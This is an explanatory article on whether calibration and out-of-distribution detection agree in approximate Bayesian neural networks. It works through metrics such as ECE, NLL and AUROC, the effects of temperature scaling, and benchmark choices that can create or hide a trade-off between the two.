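# Calibration versus out-of-distribution detection in approximate Bayesian neural networks

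## What do calibration and out-of-distribution detection measure in a Bayesian neural network?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A distribution over them yields a spread of outputs for each input, which is meant to show how much to trust the prediction. Researchers mostly check this by measuring calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Calibration is how closely a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often it is right on data like its training data. OOD detection tests whether a number computed from the outputs tends to be higher for inputs unlike the training data than for inputs like it. Nobody can compute a BNN of realistic size exactly, so nearly all published results on either measure are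 for approximations.

### From weights to predictions

A classifier with $K$ classes uses weights $w$ to compute $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, from an input $x$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p(y=k \mid x, w) = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Ordinary training looks for a single good $w$. The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. Most users choose a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) call this the de facto standard and find it troubling that so few people consider alternatives.

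The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights given both:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The single most probable setting under the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$, taking logarithms gives

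$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \Big[ -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second is weight decay, which penalizes large weights and is already part of many training recipes. Ordinary training with weight decay is therefore MAP estimation, so the MAP network is the natural baseline for any Bayesian method.

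A BNN does not stop at one setting. Its prediction, the posterior predictive, averages the network's outputs over the whole posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

This integral has no closed form for a neural network. Brute force does not help either: as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, point out, it runs over a space of millions of dimensions in which the posterior has many peaks. Practitioners replace the posterior by a manageable distribution $q(w)$, draw $M$ weight settings from it and average:

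$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim q(w).$$

Drawing more samples from $q$ reduces sampling error, but not the error from using $q$ in place of the true posterior. Most of the debate in this field is about the choice of $q$.

A few choices recur:

- The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there, wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. Its sampled and linearised versions turn that Gaussian into predictions differently.
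- Mean-field variational inference usually fits a Gaussian too, with every weight independent of the others, but finds the means and variances by optimisation. The quantity it minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between $q$ and the posterior.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. It keeps doing so at prediction time and treats each random pass as a sample.
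- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, passes through late in training.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each trained independently from a different random start, whose predictions the user averages. It amounts to a handful of MAP estimates with equal weight.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and records where it goes. Run for long enough it produces samples from the true posterior, which is why it serves as the reference, but Izmailov and colleagues report that one sample can cost tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

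Laplace, mean-field variational inference, MC dropout and SWAG all describe the posterior around one peak. A deep ensemble reaches several peaks but keeps only a single point from each. In their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give this difference as the usual explanation for why ensembles have tended to beat approximate BNNs in benchmarks.

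The theory often uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is completely specified by a mean function and a kernel, which sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses Gaussian processes because a BNN of infinite width becomes one under a suitable prior, and the posterior then has an exact formula for regression with Gaussian noise.

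### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model was trained on too little data (epistemic uncertainty). As an example of aleatoric uncertainty, D'Angelo and Henning describe a photograph so blurry that it lacks the information needed to identify the object. No amount of further training data would settle what the object is. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right. If the training set has only ten photographs of huskies, many weight settings fit all ten, and some of them classify the next husky as a wolf. More photographs would rule those settings out.

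In a BNN, the spread of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty. Using BNNs for OOD detection assumes that weight settings which all fit the training data will give similar outputs on familiar inputs and widely varying outputs elsewhere, an assumption that D'Angelo and Henning question. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

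### Calibration and its measures

Write $\hat{y}$ for the class to which the network gives the highest probability and $\hat{p}$ for that probability, its confidence. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Checking this exactly would take infinitely many predictions at every confidence level, so the standard measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups the $n$ test predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares averages:

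$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \,\big| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the fraction of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 in a bin with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.72. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.038$. The absolute value hides the fact that the first bin is overconfident and the second slightly underconfident.

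Much of the interest in calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues' comparison of an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of a five-layer network with a 1998 design closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network with a 2016 design was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

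ECE leaves a good deal out. Its value depends on the choice of bins. It looks only at the top class, whereas the stricter condition in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right: among all inputs that receive the vector $p$, each class $k$ must occur with frequency $p_k$. And ECE gives no credit for telling easy inputs from hard ones. Two other measures do. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for the probability that the network gave to the true label:

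$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \bar{p}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( \bar{p}(k \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k] \big)^2.$$

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. They reward both calibration and sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted probabilities are. With two equally common classes, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for both on every input has an ECE of zero, and so does one that outputs 0.9 for its chosen class and is right 90% of the time. The first has an NLL of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and a Brier score of 0.50, while the second scores 0.33 and 0.18. The two scoring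 rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the true label received probability 0.001, the NLL penalty is 6.9, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, whereas the Brier penalty for a single prediction is at most 2. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate a comparison by NLL.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. For example, a picture of a house number is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of vehicles and animals. Less clear cases have no agreed mathematical definition. D'Angelo and Henning treat inputs as OOD if they are unlikely under the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs or lie outside its support, the region where the density is above zero,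 but they don't present this as the right definition. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve the term for classes absent from the training data, while others extend it to changes of style, context or domain even where the classes overlap. A pencil sketch of a dog, given to a network trained on photographs of dogs, is OOD only in the broader sense.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adopts a more formal version of the task from earlier work, in which the learner must tell two distributions apart. The learner observes $D_{\text{in}}$ during training and must then assign each test input to either $D_{\text{in}}$ or $D_{\text{out}}$, which appears only at test time. If the supports overlap, no rule is perfect in general, because an input in the overlap could have come from either distribution.

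Calibration has no obvious meaning for inputs from new classes, because none of the labels the network can output is correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) measures accuracy, Brier score and ECE on increasingly distorted images, whose original labels still apply. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on notMNIST, a collection of letters in various typefaces, it examines the spread of the predicted probabilities instead.

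### Ranking inputs by unfamiliarity

An OOD detector needs a detection score $s(x)$, a number computed for each input to rank how unfamiliar it is. Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how costly false alarms and misses are. The most common measure avoids the choice. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the trade-off between detections and false alarms over all thresholds, and it equals a simple probability:

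$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

with $x_{\text{out}}$ a random OOD input and $x_{\text{in}}$ a random ID one. If three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, and the true labels play no part.

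The usual scores for a BNN are all computed from the $M$ sampled predictions. Here $p_m$ is the vector of class probabilities from weight sample $w_m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these vectors, and $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy of a probability vector. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The table gives each score for two inputs to a two-class network with two weight samples. For input A, both samples give (0.5, 0.5). For input B, one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99).

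| Detection score | Formula (higher = more unfamiliar) | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, subtracted from 1 | $1 - \max_k \bar{p}_k$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy | $H[\bar{p}]$ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | $H[\bar{p}] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$ | 0 | 0.64 |
| Variance of the outputs | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$ | 0 | 0.24 |

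Maximum softmax probability and predictive entropy depend only on the averaged prediction, so they mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous but familiar image can score as high as an unfamiliar one if their averaged predictions are the same. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual samples, which is the aleatoric part, from predictive entropy, leaving the part due to differences between the samples' predictions. The variance across samples also depends only on these differences, though some researchers compute it on the network's raw outputs instead of on probabilities. D'Angelo and Henning use a disagreement score of this type throughout to avoid mistaking ambiguous inputs for OOD ones.

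Mutual information is not a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty either. Gillis and Trappenberg relay the criticism that it stays low when the sampled predictions differ but each spreads its probability across classes. For example, two samples at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.02. A single MAP network also has just one weight setting, so its mutual information and variance are zero for every input, and only the first two scores can rank inputs. Differences between a BNN and a MAP network may therefore reflect the scores used as much as the models.

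Maximum softmax probability remains the standard baseline for out-of-distribution detection, largely because of *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on handwritten digits and fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being correct. Even so, its confidence was lower on noise than on digits often enough to give an AUROC of 0.90.

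A method can also be well calibrated on test data yet detect unfamiliar inputs less well than a poorly calibrated method. When Fortuin and colleagues replaced the Gaussian prior with heavier-tailed ones in small networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, calibration improved and OOD detection got worse. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found a related conflict in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. Giving each member of a large ensemble its own approximate posterior improved results on OOD data but often made predictions on familiar data worse.

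## Does good calibration imply good detection of unfamiliar inputs?

Neither good calibration nor good OOD detection implies the other, because ECE and AUROC depend on such different parts of a network's output that either can be perfect while the other is poor. Some papers nonetheless expect calibration to help detection. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), for example, prefers calibrated networks on the grounds that they give low confidence to unseen inputs.

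### Why neither measure constrains the other

ECE uses only ID test inputs. Someone could replace the network's output on every OOD input with anything at all, and its ECE would stay the same. So would its accuracy, NLL and Brier score on ID data. AUROC does use the ID inputs, but only through the order of the detection scores. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(s(x_{\text{out}})) > g(s(x_{\text{in}}))$ exactly when $s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})$, and ties remain ties, so

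$$\text{AUROC}(g \circ s) = \text{AUROC}(s).$$

For instance, squaring every confidence turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36. This can greatly increase a network's ECE but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

The extreme case is a model that ignores its input and gives every class the same probability. If the classes are equally common, it is perfectly calibrated, as Huang, Park and Simeone (2024) point out in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*. But it has the same confidence on every input, so its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 0.5.

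More realistic models can come apart in the same way. Suppose two models for a two-class task are equally accurate but differ in their confidence:

| Inputs | Accuracy of both models | Confidence of Model A | Confidence of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half of the ID inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Harder half of the ID inputs | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| OOD inputs | no correct label | 0.95 for half, 0.65 for half | 0.55 |

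Model A's confidence equals its accuracy in both halves, so its ECE is 0. But it gives OOD inputs the same mixture of confidences as ID inputs. A random OOD input has lower confidence than a random ID input in a quarter of pairs, higher confidence in another quarter and equal confidence in the rest, so the AUROC is $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Model B is underconfident by 0.20 on the easier half and by 0.05 on the harder half, so its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. But it gives every OOD input lower confidence than every ID input, so its AUROC is 1.

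Any strictly increasing map that sends 0.75 to 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.65 brings Model B's ECE to 0. Such a map must send 0.55 to something below 0.65, so the OOD inputs still have the lowest confidence and the AUROC stays at 1. The recalibrated model is perfect on both measures, so there is no general trade-off between ECE and AUROC. No such map can improve Model A's OOD detection, because its confidences contain nothing that separates its OOD inputs from its ID ones.

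The map must be strictly increasing. Some recalibration methods replace every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy, which creates ties. If 0.60 and 0.55 fell into the same bin, Model B's OOD inputs would tie with the harder half of its ID inputs, and its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.75.

Ambiguous inputs come closest to forcing a conflict between calibration and OOD detection. Suppose 10% of the ID inputs in a two-class task are so blurry that both labels are equally likely, and a model correctly gives each class a probability of 0.5. Confidence cannot go below 0.5 with two classes, so an OOD input can at best tie with these inputs, and maximum softmax probability cannot achieve an AUROC above 0.95. This limit comes from the detection score. Mutual information avoids it because it measures disagreement between weight samples, which can all give each class 0.5 on a blurry input.

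Calibration and OOD detection are even less closely linked when the detection score measures disagreement between a BNN's samples, as mutual information does. Two BNNs could have the same averaged prediction for every input, and so the same ECE, accuracy and NLL. Their AUROCs could still be 0.5 and 1, if the first BNN's samples agree on every input, making its mutual information always zero, while the second's agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones.

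### What temperature scaling does to the order of inputs

The standard way to recalibrate a trained classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled ID data held out from training. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same. The effect on the order of inputs is less simple. If $d_k$ is the gap between the largest logit and that of a rival class $k$, the confidence is

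$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}} e^{-d_k/T}}.$$

With two classes, there is only one gap between the logits, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore preserves the order of inputs by confidence and leaves the AUROC of maximum softmax probability unchanged. Applying it to Model B with $T = 0.5$ changes confidences of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.90, 0.69 and 0.60. The ECE falls from 0.125 to 0.046, though no single temperature can bring it to zero here, and the AUROC stays at 1.

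With three or more classes, changing the temperature $T$ can reverse which of two inputs the network is more confident about. For example, input P could have logits (8, 7, 0) and input Q logits (1.8, 0, 0). The network is then slightly less confident about P (0.73) than about Q (0.75) at $T = 1$, but more confident about P (0.62) than about Q (0.55) at $T = 2$.

The reason is that P has one serious rival class while Q has two equal ones. With $r_k = e^{-d_k}$, the sum in the formula becomes $\sum_k r_k^{1/T}$. For $T > 1$ the function $r^{1/T}$ is concave, so among inputs with the same confidence at $T = 1$, and hence the same $\sum_k r_k$, the new sum is largest when the rivals are equal. Raising the temperature therefore lowers confidence most for inputs with equal rivals. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022) gives a similar theorem for networks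 that classify what a user's request is about.

Whether the reordering helps detection depends on which inputs have two dominant logits. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) describes a case where it helps, in networks that classify each pixel of an image. Pixels on the border between two objects have two dominant logits and low confidence, so the detector wrongly flags them as outliers. The outlier pixels that the detector misses do not follow this pattern, and a higher temperature separates them better from the border pixels. The same change would make detection worse if the OOD inputs were the ones with two dominant logits.

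*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, analyses what happens at high temperatures. Expanding the exponentials gives

$$\hat{p}_T \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)},$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap $d_k$ and $U_2$ the average squared gap. In its experiments, $U_1$ tended to give ID images higher scores than OOD images, and $U_2$ pulled the other way. As $T$ grows, the $U_2$ term fades and the order of inputs settles into the order of $U_1$. Detection improved with temperature and then levelled off.

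The temperatures that work well for ODIN are far too high for calibration. At $T = 1000$, a ten-class network whose top logit exceeds every other logit by 20 has a confidence of only 0.102. But a user can compute the probabilities at one temperature and the detection score at another, so using ODIN doesn't require sacrificing calibration.

Temperature scaling clearly improves calibration in measurements, but its effect on detection varies with the score and the OOD data. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), it cut the ECE of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.015 to 0.003 without changing its accuracy of 96.2%. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) uses a detection score based on gradients instead of confidence. The score's average AUROC was 0.863 at temperature $T = 1$, 0.861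 at $T = 2$ and 0.772 at $T = 32$. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increased the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.917 on one OOD dataset and lowered it from 0.903 to 0.873 on another. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), the performance of a detector built on a model trained on images and text rose with temperature and then fell.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

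No theorem links the two metrics, so a reported trade-off between them must be a property of particular networks. "Trade-off" can mean that methods with better calibration tend to be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, that changing one setting of one method improves one metric and worsens the other, or that training for one goal interferes with training for the other.

A pattern across methods is hard to interpret if only some of them include recalibration. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compared their classifier of the same name with ten existing methods. VOLTA had an ECE of 0.010, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the others. But VOLTA includes temperature scaling, which users could also add to methods such as MC dropout, so that step alone may explain part of the gap.

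Whether a trade-off appears can depend on temperature scaling. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two collections of ultrasound images. Two of the classifiers differ only in their training loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the other uses evidential deep learning, which trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The OOD images were fetal scans for one collection and lung scans for the other. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and AUROC is computed from maximum softmax probability before any scaling.

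| OOD images | Training loss | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal scans | Cross-entropy | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.936 |
| Fetal scans | Evidential | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.961 |
| Lung scans | Cross-entropy | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.933 |
| Lung scans | Evidential | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.930 |

With fetal scans as the OOD data, evidential training is better on both measures before scaling. After scaling, cross-entropy has the lower ECE, so the same networks seem to show a trade-off even though their detection scores haven't changed. With lung scans, cross-entropy is better calibrated both before and after scaling, and the AUROCs are nearly equal. An apparent trade-off can therefore depend on whether a paper computes both measures on the same version of the model. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes the version clear for AUROC by stating that it applies no recalibration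 before scoring.

A larger collection of networks points, if anything, away from a trade-off. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection but with different training recipes. They list each network's ECE beside its average AUROC. A selection, named by training recipe:

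| Training recipe | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 1.5% | 0.881 |
| timm D | 3.0% | 0.835 |
| NoisyMix | 12.9% | 0.864 |
| MixUp | 20.4% | 0.841 |
| TorchVision 2 | 41.3% | 0.743 |

The worst-calibrated network in this selection is also the worst detector, and the best-calibrated one is the best. The two rankings differ for the networks in between. NoisyMix, for example, has four times the ECE of timm D but a higher AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues did not compute a correlation with ECE, and five rows are too few to estimate one reliably.

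Their explanation for the weak detectors suggests that weak detection and poor calibration have a common cause. Aggressive regularisation, as in MixUp and TorchVision 2, narrows the range of the top logits and makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more. The narrower range also changes the confidences, and therefore the ECE. If that is what happened, recalibration could remove much of the 41.3% calibration error but leave most of the overlap.

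Higher accuracy does not reliably imply better detection either. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, examined 525 classifiers and found that more accurate ones tended to detect new classes better. So did classifiers whose confidence was better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, but this again depends on the order of the confidence values, not their calibration. Krumpl and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and detection AUROC among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe, but −0.08 among networks above that level. They suspect that earlier studies mixed up the effects of training and architecture.

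Part of the link between accuracy and detection comes from the detection score used. Krumpl and colleagues found that maximum softmax probability separated out-of-distribution images from correctly classified in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.677. A well-calibrated network should have low confidence on images that it often gets wrong, and those are the in-distribution images that this score confuses with out-of-distribution ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from the network's internal layers, had an AUROC of 0.897 on both groups.

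A narrower claim is that ECE and AUROC conflict along one setting, such as the prior variance or the weight of a penalty in the loss, because they are best at different values of it. This is harmless for ODIN's temperature, since the user can keep one temperature for the probabilities and another for the detection score. The prior variance is harder to separate in this way because it changes the posterior behind both. Still, varying one setting only shows that none of its values is best for both measures while everything else stays fixed. The conflict may disappear after recalibrating the model at each value or changing another setting.

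Huang and colleagues mean the third sense, a conflict between training objectives. They train BNNs with one penalty for miscalibration on ID data and another for confidence on OOD examples, and report that there is generally a trade-off between the two goals. The network uses the same weights for both kinds of input, so lowering its confidence on unfamiliar inputs can also lower it on familiar ones. In his thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) also writes of "conflicting ID and OOD objectives".

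The conflict does not always appear. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) also trains on outliers, but adds a term that pulls average confidence on in-distribution data towards training accuracy, which reduced calibration error on test data.

If training leaves a network underconfident on familiar inputs, it has Model B's problem, which recalibration can largely fix. Lost accuracy, or a lost ability to tell easy inputs from hard ones, is harder to recover. NLL after temperature scaling is a better test for such damage than ECE, because a better temperature can no longer explain the difference between networks. In the ultrasound experiment with fetal scans, this NLL was 0.376 for cross-entropy and 0.443 for evidential training, but evidential training had the higher AUROC, so the two measures still conflicted after temperature scaling. With lung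 scans, cross-entropy again had the lower NLL (0.087 against 0.109), and its detection was no worse.

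## How is detection of unfamiliar inputs benchmarked?

The usual way to benchmark OOD detection is to train a network on one dataset and check whether its detection score separates that dataset's test inputs from the inputs of another dataset. The result depends on the network, the OOD data, the detection score, the tuning data and the number of training runs. Changing any of these can make a trade-off with calibration appear or disappear.

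### The protocol

A typical experiment with a BNN goes as follows:

1. Train the network on the training set of the ID dataset, for example CIFAR-10, and fit the approximate posterior.
2. Choose the remaining settings, such as the prior variance, on held-out data.
3. Compute accuracy, ECE and NLL on the ID test set.
4. Compute a detection score for every input in the ID test set and in the test set of a second dataset, ignoring the second dataset's labels.
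5. Compute the AUROC from the two sets of scores, then repeat with other OOD datasets and new training runs.

Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) ran an early benchmark of this kind in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They trained a standard network and four models they class as Bayesian, including MC dropout and SWAG, on each of several image datasets, using the others as OOD data. The Bayesian models detected OOD images better than the standard network, and SWAG had the best balance between detection and accuracy. Detection was harder when the training and OOD datasets shared even a few classes.

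### Near and far datasets

Most papers pair two datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 often appears with SVHN (Street View House Numbers) or CIFAR-100, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, often appears with FashionMNIST.

*OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a shared benchmark of the same name that divides OOD datasets into two groups. Near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ clearly in style or setting. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because both contain small photographs of objects. The distinction is not always obvious. For example, *OpenOOD* counts FashionMNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because their backgrounds look alike, although FashionMNIST shows clothes and MNIST shows digits.

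The benchmark's second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), adds larger datasets and stricter rules. For instance, it excludes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. The table shows three of the four standard benchmarks and the average AUROC that maximum softmax probability achieves on each with an ordinary network.

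| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.760 | 0.852 |

Near-OOD data are not always harder to detect than far-OOD data, as the CIFAR-100 row shows. For ImageNet they are harder by construction, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them. They could not sort the datasets by content because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied.

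OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods, but its main results include no approximate BNN or deep ensemble, so they can't be used to rank Bayesian methods. (The entry "MCD" is a method that trains on outlier images, not MC dropout.) The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), which compares 14 methods. These include deep ensembles, MC dropout, SWAG and last-layer Laplace, which applies a Laplace approximation to the final layer's weights only. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the methods ranked similarly on near-OOD and far-OOD data (correlation 0.92).

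Researchers also create their own dataset pairs beyond the standard image benchmarks. Paplhám and colleagues added eight image collections from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and tested each against the others. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD data were two similar collections, SNLI and QNLI.

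These are all ordinary datasets, with no inputs designed to fool a detector. Mitros and colleagues tested attacks in a separate experiment, using images with small changes chosen to alter the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues warn that such attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, so a high AUROC on these datasets is not evidence that a detector can withstand them.

### FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs.

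Li and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. The two versions can differ greatly. If 90% of OOD inputs score higher than every ID input and the other 10% score lower than every ID input, the AUROC is 0.90. To flag 95% of OOD inputs, the detector must also flag every ID input, so the first version of FPR95 is 1. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector misses only the low-scoring OOD inputs, so the second version is 0.10.

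AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. AUPR is the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that flags 90% of OOD inputs and 10% of ID inputs has a precision of 0.90 when there are equal numbers of each. With 100 OOD inputs and 10,000 ID inputs, it flags 90 OOD inputs and 1,000 ID inputs, so its precision falls to 0.08, while its AUROC stays the same. *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends AUPR for cases where OOD inputs are rare.

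The ratio of OOD to ID inputs in a benchmark usually depends only on the sizes of the datasets. SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so random scores give an AUPR of about 0.72 when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN is the OOD data. A high AUPR on this pair is therefore weak evidence that a method detects OOD inputs well when they are rare.

### How benchmark choices create or hide a trade-off

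Which of two methods detects OOD inputs better can depend on the OOD dataset. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a BNN and an ordinary network on 500 MNIST digits. One of their detection scores is the distance from an input's logits to those of nearby training inputs. With this score, the BNN had the higher AUROC on FashionMNIST (0.807 against 0.771) but the lower one on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (0.883 against 0.991). If the BNN were also better calibrated, testing only on Omniglot would show a trade-off between calibration and OOD detection, while testing only on FashionMNIST would not.

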